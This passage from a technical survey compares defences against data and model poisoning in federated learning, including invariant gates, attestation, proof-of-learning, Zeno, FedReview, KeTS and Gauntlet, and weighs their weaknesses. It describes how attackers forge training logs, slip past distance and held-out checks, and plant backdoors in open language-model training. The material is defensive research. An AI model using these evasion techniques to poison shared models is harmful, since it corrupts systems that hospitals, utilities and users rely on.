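The repair also weakens the poison, because it distorts the readings that the attacker wants the model to learn. In one repaired batch, a flow meter read −62 cubic metres per hour, which a simple check for impossible values would presumably have caught. Repair alone reduced the recall loss from replay poisoning by 55%. When the gate also excluded the batches the attacker couldn't repair, the reduction rose to 78% (95% confidence interval 57 to 97%). These figures pool five aggregation rules.

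The effect is modest in absolute terms. With plain averaging, the detector's recall on the targeted attacks was 19.8% when only the honest plants trained it, 13.3% after replay poisoning and 18.6% with the gate. It missed most of the targeted readings in all three cases. The F1 score over all readings barely changed between the honest and the poisoned model, so a coordinator watching only that score would not have noticed the poisoning.

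There are good reasons to expect less than 78% elsewhere. The calculation includes only runs in which the unrepaired attack reduced recall by at least one point, which were 11 of the 20 runs for averaging. It also depends on a set of nine invariants. Nijsse and colleagues began with five, which missed a ten-hour attack in the SWaT record, and then loosened the mining criteria until they got an invariant that caught it. With the original five, excluding batches added no statistically significant benefit beyond the effect of repair. The evidence on damage comes only from SWaT. On WADI, replay never reduced recall by a full point, and on BATADAL, the gate admitted all the repaired batches.

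The method also needs a process that obeys known equations and has enough meters. On data from a boiler and steam turbine, the mining found only three weak invariants, and the gate admitted every update. The method would be even harder to apply to patient records. Some errors, such as a negative age, are clearly impossible, but a hospital could swap deaths and survivals without breaking any law of nature.

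### Keeping the readings private

Checking the invariants directly would require each plant to upload its readings. Nijsse and colleagues built a prototype that uses zero-knowledge proofs instead:

1. The plant commits to a batch of 1,024 rows. The commitment is a Merkle root, a single fingerprint from which the plant can later prove that a particular row was in the batch.
2. Once all the plants have committed, the coordinator publishes an unpredictable number that selects 32 rows.
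3. The plant proves that these rows belong to the committed batch and that at most one of them breaks an invariant. The rows stay hidden.

Generating the proof took 12.0 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes of memory on an Apple M3 Pro. The proof is 806 bytes, and the coordinator checks it in 0.29 seconds. If the check fails, the coordinator doesn't learn which invariant was broken, so an honest plant with a faulty sensor gets no explanation. The invariants are public and reveal something about how the plant is built.

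Sampling makes the proof cheap but less exact than the full gate. An honest batch passes 98.5% of the time, so in a federation of ten honest plants, chance alone would exclude at least one of them in about one round out of seven. In the researchers' simulation, the proof caught 99.8% of replayed attacks in which 23% of rows failed. It is much weaker near the limit. If 2% of the rows fail, twice what the gate allows, the probability of finding at most one among 32 is about

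$$0.98^{32} + 32 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{31} \approx 0.87$$

so such a batch would usually pass.

A bigger gap, which Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge, is that nothing connects the update to the committed batch. A hostile plant can commit honest readings, prove that they obey the invariants, and then train on something else. All the protection described above depends on each participant training only on the batch it committed. A plant can also cut honest recordings into pieces and rearrange them, since only the rows at the joins break an invariant.

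### Recording what the training program does

To connect an update to the data behind it, the coordinator needs to know what happened on the participant's machine. Attestation provides signed evidence of this, usually from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor with its own memory and signing key. This area is designed to prevent other software on the machine, including malware, from reading the key or altering the memory.

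Simple attestation shows which program a machine loaded, but an attacker can still take over that program while it runs. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents Sentinel, a system that records what the program does during the run. It tracks the control flow, which is the order in which the program's parts execute, and the use of important variables.

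1. The federation's operator adds recording instructions to the training program before distributing it.
2. In each round, the coordinator sends the participant the current model and a new random challenge.
3. While the participant trains, a recorder in the protected area logs the program's jumps, calls and returns. It also logs how the program uses the training data, settings, weights, gradients (the calculated directions for changing the weights) and errors.
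4. The protected area signs a hash of the control-flow record $CF_i$, the variable record $CV_i$, the update $\delta_i$ and the challenge $ch_i$:

$$\sigma_i = \operatorname{Sign}\big(H(CF_i, CV_i, \delta_i, ch_i)\big)$$

5. The coordinator checks the signature and compares the records with what the approved program should do. It refuses the update if, for example, the program jumped to an unknown routine or the weights changed outside a training step.

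Because the signature covers the update, a participant can't run the approved program and then send a different update. The challenge prevents the participant from reusing an old report. Only the recorder runs inside the protected area, which is usually small, while training runs outside it.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a federation of 100 participants that classified clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). One type of attack redirected the program to a malicious training routine. Another left the control flow intact but replaced the honest update with a hostile one. Attempts to plant a backdoor succeeded on 8.4 to 70.5% of the trigger images under plain averaging and on 97.8 to 99.9% under Krum. Under Sentinel, the success rate was zero in all eight cases. The attacks were adapted from ones aimed at Krum, which may explain why Krum did worst.

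The zero is less impressive than it looks, because every attack interfered with the program or its variables, which the recorder monitors. It confirms that Sentinel detects these violations, much as TBFL's tests confirmed that its registry rejects participants without credentials. Zhang and colleagues also report that Sentinel had the highest accuracy under attacks meant to cause general damage, but their figures don't fully support this. In one CIFAR-10 test, the median reached 68.5% and Sentinel 67.2%. In another, they list 88.5% for Krum, but no other method exceeded 69%, so that entry is probably a mistake.

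The overhead is moderate. On Raspberry Pi computers, recording lengthened training by 8.7 to 20.0% and used less than 1% more memory. The coordinator needed at most 6.3 milliseconds to verify a report. Reports grow with the amount of training and reached 119 kilobytes for a single pass over 256 images. The largest network tested was MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier designed for phones, so these figures are weak evidence about large models trained on graphics processors.

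### The limits of trusted hardware

Sentinel makes the training data read-only before training starts, so malware can't alter it during training. But if the hospital reverses the labels in the file before the program loads it, the program will still run as approved and train on the false labels. The coordinator has never seen the file and has nothing to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues present Sentinel as a defence against data poisoning, but it can defend only against poisoning that interferes with the running program.

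The evidence also depends on the protected hardware, the recorder and some privileged software on the participant's machine all working correctly. Zhang and colleagues consider battlefield devices that an enemy attacks through software, and they don't claim to defend against someone with physical access. An insider such as a hostile hospital, however, owns its machines and can open them whenever it likes. Evidence from trusted hardware is therefore more reliable when the threat is malware on an honest participant's machine than when it is the participant itself.

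Even so, attestation could help with the gap in the water-plant scheme. If the recorder also hashed the data the program loaded, the coordinator could check that hash against the batch the plant had proved compliant. Neither group tested this combination.

### Repeating part of the training

Another way to check a calculation is to do some of it again. In proof-of-learning, the participant keeps a log of its training, from which a verifier can repeat selected steps. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, describe the procedure:

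1. The participant saves the model's weights every $k$ steps. It also records which training examples it used at each step, signatures of that data, and the training settings.
2. The verifier loads one set of saved weights, $W_t$, and repeats the next $k$ steps with the same examples.
3. The verifier compares its result, $W'_{t+k}$, with the weights the participant saved, and accepts the steps if

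$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) < \delta$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance.

The tolerance $\delta$ has to be above zero because graphics processors can produce slightly different results from the same calculation. To save work, the verifier repeats only the steps with the largest changes in each pass over the data, on the assumption that a forger will need large changes somewhere.

Proof-of-learning was originally meant to let a company prove that it had trained a model rather than stolen it. Forging a training log was supposed to take at least as much computation as training the model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that produces valid logs with significantly less.

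One such attack works as follows on a model with a single weight. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, and a participant wants to pass off a jump from 0 to 1 as honest training. The participant invents a log with 20 steps of 0.05 each, and for each step supplies examples altered so that training on them barely changes the weight. When the verifier repeats a step, the weight stays almost where it was, about 0.05 from the next entry in the log. This is within the tolerance, so every step passes, although no training moved the weight to 1.

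Fang and colleagues showed that the verifier can defeat this attack with more frequent checkpoints and a tighter tolerance. But they also found attacks that needed less computation and worked under a wider range of settings. For instance, an attacker can exploit the rule about large changes by including some large genuine steps, which the verifier repeats instead of the false ones. A tolerance that scales with the size of each step stopped every attack known at the time, but they couldn't prove that it would stop new ones. They concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how deep learning works.

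Later versions have improved on this. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) removes much of the need for a tolerance by controlling the differences between processors. An auditor needed 13.5 seconds to check 11 seconds of training. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much gradients normally differ between ten types of graphics processor, and treats anything beyond that range as a deviation. The trainer must commit to its log before a random draw decides which parts a committee will repeat, so it can't prepare for the check. None of the five kinds of attack tested against OVIG succeeded, including one that adapted to the rule, whereas the original proof-of-learning failed in at least one setting. OVIG required 14.3% more computation.

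That figure depends on checking only a sample and on making cheaters forfeit a deposit. The scheme also needs an honest majority on the committee. It is designed to detect only deviations large enough to show up in the gradients.

For a federation, the bigger problem is privacy, because the verifier needs the training examples to repeat a step. A hospital would have to hand over the patient records behind every step it was asked to justify. Su and colleagues state that their system doesn't keep data private during disputes. They designed it for a company that pays someone else to train on its data and therefore knows what the right data is, whereas in a federation only the participant under suspicion knows this.

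### Proving every training step

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the participant doesn't have to reveal its examples. It commits to its data and to the starting model, then proves that each step, including the prediction, the calculation of the gradients and the change to the weights, followed the agreed program. The coordinator doesn't have to trust the participant's hardware or choose a tolerance. A valid proof also ties the update to the committed data, which the water-plant prototype doesn't do.

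The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proofs. The table shows some reported figures. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report those for Kaizen in *zkLLMPoT*. Xia and colleagues report those for VeriLoRA and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), and warn that differences in hardware, number formats and security levels make direct comparison unreliable.

| System | What it trains | Time to prove one step |
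|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | image classifier with 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA adapters for models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA adapters, model size not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |

VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training they cover. A participant that trains an adapter for 100 steps in a round would need roughly three and a half to seven hours to prove them all. At the rate reported for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, it would need 28 to 52 minutes, on two to four graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A hospital consortium that runs one round a day might accept that, but a phone couldn't do it.

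Xia and colleagues explain why the proofs are so slow. Graphics processors are built to multiply low-precision numbers quickly, but many proof systems use exact arithmetic on integers of about 256 bits. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value, not just the final weights. For one adapter step on a model with seven billion weights, the prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the job fitted on one processor only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

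*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) tries to reduce the delay by letting a participant send its update immediately and generate the proof in the background. By default, a failed proof can trigger a challenge only after a grace period of two epochs. Training can continue in the meantime, but an update may influence the model before anyone knows whether its proof is valid. If the proof fails, the coordinator has to undo the update's effect. Much of the work specific to federated learning is at an early stage. For example, one test in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) used a model with only 1,000 weights.

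Proving something about the finished model takes much less computation than proving how it was trained. In Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the trainer can't change the model after seeing the texts, it can't tailor the model to the test. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the training took. They got these estimates by adding up measured times for the main operations, run on artificial numbers, so a complete system might be slower.

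Such a proof doesn't show whether the trainer followed the agreed program or what data it used. It also offers little to a coordinator that can read the updates, since the coordinator can apply the update and run the test itself. It would be more useful where encryption hides the updates.

### What a dishonest participant could still do

| Evidence | What the coordinator relies on | What a dishonest participant could still do |
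|---|---|---|
| Proof that data obeys physical invariants | cryptography, and the participant training on the data it committed | train on other data, tamper with the update, or invent readings that obey the invariants |
| Sentinel's signed record | protected hardware, the recorder and privileged software | load falsified data, or attack the hardware physically |
| Proof-of-learning | a good tolerance, a good choice of steps, and access to the data | hide false steps within the tolerance or where nobody checks, or train correctly on falsified data |
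| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | cryptography and a correct description of the training program | train correctly on falsified data |

Proofs of training give the strongest guarantee about the calculation, but Sentinel requires far less computation if the coordinator trusts the hardware. Neither detects false labels. A water federation could require a proof of training and a proof of physical compliance for the same committed batch, which would prevent a plant from proving compliance for one batch and training on another. Until proofs of training require less computation, Nijsse and colleagues suggest repeating the training in occasional rounds on batches that the plant reveals, which would sacrifice some privacy but take little computation.

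The hospital with reversed labels would pass all the checks on code and computation, and the tank-balance check does not apply to its data. The coordinator would have to detect the effect of the false labels in the update itself.

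## Judging an update by its content

The coordinator can look for that effect by applying the update to a copy of the shared model and testing the copy on held-out data, examples reserved for testing. An update from a hospital with reversed labels should make the copy worse at predicting which patients die.

### The Zeno score

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, turned this test into a score. Let $L(w)$ be the loss of a model with weights $w$ on the held-out examples, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. If $g_i$ is the change that participant $i$ proposes to the current weights $w_t$, its score is

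$$s_i = L(w_t) - L(w_t + g_i) - \rho \lVert g_i \rVert^2$$

The first two terms give how much the update reduces the loss. The last term penalizes the update's size, and $\rho$ sets the weight of the penalty. Xie and colleagues added the penalty because a small bad update does less harm and is easier for honest updates to cancel.

Suppose the model is a single number, currently 0, the best value is 1, and the loss is $(w-1)^2$, so it starts at 1. With $\rho = 0.1$, four updates get these scores:

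| Update | Loss afterwards | Loss reduction | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.725 |
| +0.4 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.016 | 0.624 |
| +1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.525 |
| −0.5 | 2.25 | −1.25 | 0.025 | −1.275 |

The updates +0.5 and +1.5 reduce the loss equally, but +1.5 overshoots the best value and receives a larger penalty for its size. The coordinator then drops the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. With $b = 1$, it drops −0.5, and the model moves to 0.8.

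An adversary gains nothing under this method by outnumbering the honest participants. A hundred copies of −0.5 would move the median to −0.5, but each would still score −1.275. Once half the participants may be hostile, a coordinator needs outside information, which the held-out data supplies. The method therefore needs only one honest participant, provided $b$ is at least the number of bad updates.

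Xie and colleagues tested this with 20 participants who trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Either 8 or 12 were faulty and trained on flipped labels or sent their updates with the sign reversed. With 12 faulty participants, Zeno converged in every experiment, while averaging, the median and Krum each failed to converge in at least one. Four held-out images per round were enough, and the coordinator drew them after the updates had arrived so that an attacker could not tailor its update to them.

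Zeno ranks updates and always drops $b$ of them, even when every client is honest. In the example, $b = 2$ would also have removed the +1.5 update, and the model would have moved only to 0.45. A coordinator could instead judge each update separately by rejecting any that scores below a fixed value, but it would have to choose that value.

The bigger difficulty is that the convergence proof assumes the held-out data represents everyone's data. Xie and colleagues ran a test in which participants held different data, but the coordinator still had the whole dataset. That is realistic in volunteer computing, where the coordinator hands out the data. In a hospital federation, nobody has such a dataset. FLTrust has the same problem.

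### Participants as reviewers

The participants do have representative data between them. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, therefore let participants do the testing:

1. The coordinator collects updates from some participants and picks others at random as reviewers, so nobody reviews their own update.
2. Each reviewer applies every update to the shared model and measures the loss on its own training data.
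3. The reviewer ranks the updates by loss and counts how many look poisoned. It counts an update if its loss exceeds the median loss by more than the typical deviation, which is the median distance of the losses from their median.
4. The coordinator takes the median of the reviewers' counts, $n_{\text{adv}}$. Each reviewer's ranking gives one vote against each of its $n_{\text{adv}}$ worst updates.
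5. The coordinator removes the $n_{\text{adv}}$ updates with the most votes and averages the rest.

In the main tests, 20 of 100 participants were malicious and sent the reverse of the average update, multiplied by five. The table gives the final accuracy on shopping records (Purchase-100), handwritten characters (EMNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| | Purchase-100 | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
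| Averaging, no attack | 85.5% | 81.1% | 87.8% |
| FedReview, no attack | 85.7% | 80.5% | 87.8% |
| Averaging, attack | 0.4% | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| Median, attack | 37.6% | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Trimmed mean, attack | 52.1% | 48.3% | 11.3% |
| FedReview, attack | 83.0% | 78.7% | 84.6% |

These gains are large, but the attack is crude. Norm clipping, which Zheng and colleagues left out of the comparison, would presumably have weakened it too.

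A malicious participant can also become a reviewer. In these tests, malicious reviewers ranked poisoned updates above honest ones. Zheng and colleagues found that FedReview still removed all the poisoned updates in most cases as long as fewer than half of the reviewers were malicious. If ten reviewers are drawn at random from 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, at least half of the reviewers are malicious in about 2.5% of rounds. With 40 malicious participants, this happens in about 36% of rounds. More reviewers would lower these figures, but each reviewer has to download and test every update. Reviewers also see other participants' individual updates, which is a privacy risk.

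The counting rule can also flag honest updates as poisoned, even when nobody is attacking. By definition, half of the losses lie within one typical deviation of the median. If the rest fall evenly on both sides, a quarter lie above the cut-off. In a round with ten honest updates, a reviewer would therefore report two or three as poisoned, and the coordinator would remove about that many. The table shows that this barely affected average accuracy, although readers can't tell from the averages whose updates the coordinator dropped. Zheng and colleagues suggest that dropping low-quality honest updates can even help.

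### CustodianFL

Other detectors need no test data, because they compare an update with earlier ones. CustodianFL, which Han, Wu and colleagues, in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, presented at a security workshop in February 2026, has two stages. The first is a quick check for signs of an attack, so that the coordinator doesn't discard anything in quiet rounds:

1. The coordinator computes the cosine similarity between each participant's new model and two references, the last shared model and the model the same participant sent in the previous round.
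2. If every similarity is at least 0.5, it averages all the models as usual.
3. Otherwise it measures each new model's distance from the last shared model, and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances.
4. It removes every model whose distance exceeds $\mu + \lambda\sigma$.

To save work, the coordinator compares only the second-to-last layer of the network. In the small image classifier that Han and colleagues used by default, this layer has 7,936 of the 1.2 million weights. The coordinator also gives the participants a zero-knowledge proof that it followed these rules. The proof takes 33 to 100 seconds to generate and 3 milliseconds to check. It protects participants from a coordinator that cheats, but the rules can still misjudge an update when the coordinator follows them.

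The first stage was right in at least 93% of cases when four of the ten participants were malicious and either sent random weights or tried to replace the shared model outright. A subtler attack could go unnoticed because the coordinator compares the full weights rather than the changes made in that round, and one round of training usually changes the weights only slightly. Even if an attacker adds a change that is perpendicular to the old weights and equal to them in magnitude, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is still 0.71.

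The second stage is called the "3σ rule" because only about 0.1% of normally distributed values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. But Han and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 by default, because this worked best when 40% of participants were malicious. A low threshold helps because the attackers' own distances raise both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose six honest models are at distance 1 and four malicious ones at distance 10. The mean is 4.6 and the standard deviation 4.65, so the malicious models lie only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Moving them further out doesn't change this, because the mean and the standard deviation grow too. Among ten participants, even a lone attacker can never be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a true 3σ rule would never remove anyone.

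A cut-off of 0.5 catches the four attackers, but in a round without attackers it would remove about 31% of honest models if their distances were normally distributed. How often this happens depends on the first stage, which starts the second if it finds even one unusual participant. Against random weights, the coordinator removed every malicious model and no honest one. For label flipping with 10% malicious participants, Han and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 2. They call this a tighter boundary, although a higher $\lambda$ removes fewer models.

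### KeTS

Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, compare each participant only with itself. They reason that an honest participant's updates keep pointing towards its own data, however odd that data is, while an attacker that recomputes the most damaging update every round keeps changing direction. Every participant starts with a trust score of 1. After each round, the coordinator compares the new update $g_i^t$ with the participant's previous one and lowers the score:

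$$d_i = 1 - \cos(g_i^t, g_i^{t-1}) + \lVert g_i^t - g_i^{t-1} \rVert, \qquad T_i^t = \max(0,\; T_i^{t-1} - 0.1\, d_i)$$

If the cosine is negative, the participant's trust score drops to zero and the coordinator never selects that participant again. The coordinator then plots a smooth curve of the distribution of trust scores, finds the last dip before 1, and averages only the updates from participants whose scores are above that dip.

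In the tests, 20 of 100 participants were malicious, knew everyone else's updates and used six attacks. KeTS kept accuracy above 82% on handwritten digits and above 60% on clothing. Plain averaging reached 83.8% and 61.3% without an attack. FLTrust matched KeTS on the digits only when the coordinator had more than 2,000 clean examples, over three times as many as a participant held.

This method is less harsh on a hospital with permanently unusual patients, but it penalises abrupt changes in a participant's updates. Gangwal and colleagues tested attackers who switched to honest updates halfway through, and the scheme expelled them all because the direction of their updates changed abruptly. It would presumably do the same to a hospital that discovers and corrects a labelling error. The score also never rises, so small losses accumulate. An honest participant with a cosine of 0.99 and a distance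 of 0.01 loses 0.002 per round, which is negligible over the 50 rounds of the tests but would bring its score to zero after 500.

The hospital with reversed labels would pass KeTS because its updates are wrong in the same way every round. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that KeTS treats such updates as benign and suggest adding the median or the trimmed mean to deal with them.

### Rare cases and attacks can look the same

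Held-out tests do catch reversed labels, but they can also turn away honest specialists. Suppose 1% of the coordinator's test patients have a rare disease. A specialist hospital sends an update that reduces the loss on these patients by 0.5 and raises it on everyone else by 0.01. The average loss reduction is

$$0.01 \times 0.5 - 0.99 \times 0.01 = -0.0049$$

so the update appears harmful. An attacker whose update raises every patient's loss by 0.0049 gets exactly the same result. The average can't separate them, although the specialist's update may be the only one in the federation that helps patients with the rare disease.

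Distance checks have the same weakness when data is uneven, because the differences between honest updates hide small malicious changes. A threshold strict enough to exclude careful attackers also excludes hospitals with unusual data.

The coordinator can do better by measuring more than one average. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, have it test each update on a small clean dataset, which it enlarges with synthetic examples, and check how far the update departs from a reference model and how fairly the resulting model treats different groups. One of their measures of unfairness is

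$$\left|\Pr(\hat{y} = 1 \mid a = 0,\, y = 1) - \Pr(\hat{y} = 1 \mid a = 1,\, y = 1)\right|$$

where $a$ is the group, $y$ the true outcome and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. If a model recognises 90% of the patients at risk in one group and 70% in the other, the difference is 0.2. The coordinator combines both checks into a trust score and admits only updates above a threshold.

Li and colleagues designed this defence against attackers who falsify attributes such as sex in their training data. Separate results for each group would also reveal the specialist's contribution, if the coordinator knew to treat patients with the rare disease as a group and had enough of them in its test data. Synthetic examples are unlikely to help with a disease that is missing from the original data.

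### Most flagged participants may be honest

Even a detector with low error rates can be wrong about most of the participants it flags, if attackers are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants are malicious, and the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 18 malicious participants and 49 honest ones, so the share of flagged participants who are malicious is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 20}{0.9 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 980} = \frac{18}{67} \approx 27\%$$

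Laboratory tests hide this problem because they include so many attackers. If 200 of the 1,000 participants were malicious, close to the share in the FedReview and KeTS tests, the same detector would be correct for about 82% of the participants it flagged. With only 20 malicious participants, a detector that wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones would be correct for fewer than 6% of those it flagged.

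Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than catching the last few attackers. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest participants instead of 5%, the share of flagged participants who are malicious would rise from 27% to about 65%. Catching all 20 attackers without reducing false alarms would raise that share only to 29%. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, and the coordinator decides separately what to do about the participant.

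False alarms also do more harm when they fall repeatedly on the same participants. If they were random, each honest participant would lose about one round in twenty, which would do little harm. But detectors flag unusual updates, so they are likely to flag participants with unusual data repeatedly. Suppose 100 of the 980 honest participants have unusual data, and the detector flags 40% of them but only 1% of the other 880. The overall rate is still 5%, but 40 of the roughly 49 false alarms fall on the 100 participants with unusual data.

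Wrongful refusals also harm the model's users. Gangwal and colleagues point out that when data is spread very unevenly, one excluded participant may hold most of the examples of a class. Such refusals can also hurt the participants that need the federation most, such as the hospitals with few deaths in Tertulino and colleagues' simulation.

There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is. Gangwal and colleagues discuss the wrongful rejection of honest outliers at length but report only accuracy, not how often it happened. Zheng and colleagues give accuracy for the whole test set, and Han and colleagues count false alarms without breaking them down by type of data. A useful evaluation would report the rejection rate separately for participants with rare classes, small datasets or recently changed data, in rounds with and without an attack.

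### Backdoors that a held-out test misses

If an attacker teaches a classifier to label cars that have a small mark as birds, and none of the coordinator's test pictures has the mark, the backdoor has no effect on the measured loss. The attacker can also train on correctly labelled pictures so that its update improves the model on ordinary inputs. The update would then receive a good Zeno score and good rankings from honest reviewers.

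The coordinator could add marked pictures to the test set, but it would have to guess the mark. Testing can catch a backdoor without a mark, such as one that affects all green cars, but can easily miss it. If one test picture in a thousand shows a green car, misclassifying every green car lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the coordinator draws only four random pictures per round, as in Zeno's tests, the chance that a given round includes a green car is 0.4%.

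The published tests provide little evidence about this threat. Xie et al., Zheng et al. and Gangwal et al. tested no backdoors. Han et al. did, but they judged success by ordinary test accuracy, which a backdoor can leave intact. CustodianFL and KeTS don't depend on test pictures, so the lack of a trigger in those pictures doesn't directly prevent them from detecting a backdoor. But an attacker who inserts a backdoor gradually and consistently from the first round could get past both.

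### Open training of language models

Held-out tests suit language models better than hospital models, because the training text is usually public and the coordinator can have a representative sample of it. This makes it possible to judge updates from complete strangers. Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe, is a scoring system for training that anyone may join without approval or identification. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in tokens. A validator, which does the coordinator's job of judging updates, scores them as follows:

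1. It runs quick checks for late or missing updates, wrong formats and outdated models. To show that its model is current, each participant sends two values from every block of weights.
2. It picks a few participants at random and measures how much a scaled-down version of each update reduces the loss on random text.
3. It ranks these participants against one another and adjusts their long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.
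4. It measures the loss reduction again on text that it had assigned to that participant alone, and compares the two results.
5. It multiplies the long-term rating by a running record of these comparisons. The participants with the highest scores enter the average with equal weight.

The ratings are necessary because the raw loss reductions varied widely from round to round, even when a participant did nothing differently. The order of the reductions within a round was more reliable.

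Copying can be detected because a participant who trained on their assigned text should improve the model more on that text than on random text. An update copied from another participant, or sent under several names, shows no such advantage, so the sender's record drifts towards zero. Each failed quick check also multiplies the record by 0.75, so four failures in a row cut it to about a third of its previous value.

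This replaces credentials with work, since every false identity has to do its own training. The payment formula also discourages false identities, because it subtracts the lowest score from each participant's score and squares the result. If someone with a score of 2 after the subtraction split their computers between two identities with 1 each, their combined share would be proportional to 2 instead of 4.

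Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. The validator evaluated five participants per round and averaged the updates from the 15 with the highest scores. The model did about as well as one they trained conventionally for the same number of steps. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, both scored 51.0%. The comparison is loose because participants could process as much text as they liked, and the total is only estimated, at 100 to 200 billion tokens (word fragments).

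*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger, later run, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors each, so the run was open in principle but expensive to join. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs included in the average. The system capped each round at 20 and kept spare participants ready to replace any who dropped out, so the difference is not a count of attackers.

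Covenant-72B performed respectably for its size. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, it scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. At least 70 identities contributed. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants because identities can change hands, but the true number could be lower if one operator held several identities.

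Both runs produced working models without a membership list, which is good evidence that scoring can keep out poor contributions but weaker evidence that it can stop determined attackers. The controlled simulations for the first run included a participant that used twice as much data and one that had fallen three steps behind, but not one that was trying to poison the model. According to the 2025 paper, the scoring may fail to detect some malicious participants, and a single huge update could do damage before the validator lowers its sender's score. To limit that damage, the system rescales updates before averaging them. Random web text is also unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger, so a participant who trained on the assigned text but also added a backdoor could earn a high score and be paid.

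## Checking updates the coordinator cannot read

Zeno, FLTrust and most other content checks require the coordinator to read each participant's update, but an update can reveal the records used to compute it. For example, a simple model might calculate a risk score by multiplying each of a patient's variables by a weight and adding a constant. If a hospital trains this model for one step on a single patient, the change in each weight equals the change in the constant times the patient's value for that variable. The coordinator can therefore recover the patient's record by dividing the change in each weight by the change in the constant.

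*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a server invents training examples, computes the update they would produce, and adjusts the examples until that update matches the real one. The attack can reconstruct images accurately to the pixel. Larger networks and more records make this harder, but not impossible.

Secure aggregation prevents such attacks by showing the coordinator only the sum of the updates, but this also hides poisoned updates, as Nath and Kasyap (2026) point out in *CQSA*.

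### How masks cancel in a sum

Suppose participant A has an update of 3 and participant B has an update of 5. They agree on a random number, 42, that the coordinator doesn't know. All arithmetic wraps round at 100, as a clock does at 12.

1. A adds the random number and sends 45.
2. B subtracts it and gets −37, which wraps round to 63.
3. The coordinator adds 45 and 63 to get 108, which wraps round to 8, the sum of the two updates.

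The 45 tells the coordinator nothing about A's update, because the mask could have been any number from 0 to 99. With more participants, each one sends

$$y_i = g_i + r_i \bmod q$$

where $g_i$ is its update, $q$ is the number at which the arithmetic wraps round, and the masks $r_i$ add up to zero. Two participants are too few in practice, since A can subtract its own 3 from the total and learn B's update. The protocols also need a recovery step for participants who drop out, because their partners' masks would otherwise remain in the sum.

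If B adds 50 to its update, the total becomes 58, and the coordinator can't tell which participant caused the change. It can't simply halve B's weight either, because half of B's mask would remain in the sum.

### Proving that a hidden update is short enough

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, let the coordinator check one property of a hidden update, its length:

1. The coordinator announces a limit. Honest participants shorten their updates if necessary.
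2. Each participant sends commitments to the numbers in its update. These hide the numbers, but the coordinator can add them up, as it can with masked values.
3. The participant attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the committed update is within the limit.
4. The coordinator discards any update whose proof fails, flags the sender, and recovers the sum of the rest.

The limit can apply to the update's ordinary length, $\sqrt{\sum_j g_{i,j}^2}$, or to the largest change in any single weight, $\max_j |g_{i,j}|$. For the ordinary length, the proof must also show that each change $g_{i,j}$ is small. Otherwise an attacker could submit a large change whose square wraps round to a small number. For example, in arithmetic that wraps round at 100, a change of 10 has a square of 100, which counts as 0.

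The updates stay private even if the coordinator is malicious and colludes with some participants. The limit holds against malicious participants only if the coordinator follows the protocol.

Like norm clipping, a length limit doesn't control an update's direction. Suppose the limit is 1 and nine honest participants each send (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. An attacker sends (−0.6, −0.8). Squaring removes the minus signs, so this update has the same length and passes. The average of the ten updates is (0.48, 0.64), so the model still moves in the right direction, but a fifth more slowly than it would without the attacker. Without the limit, the attacker could have sent (−5.4, −7.2) and cancelled all nine honest updates.

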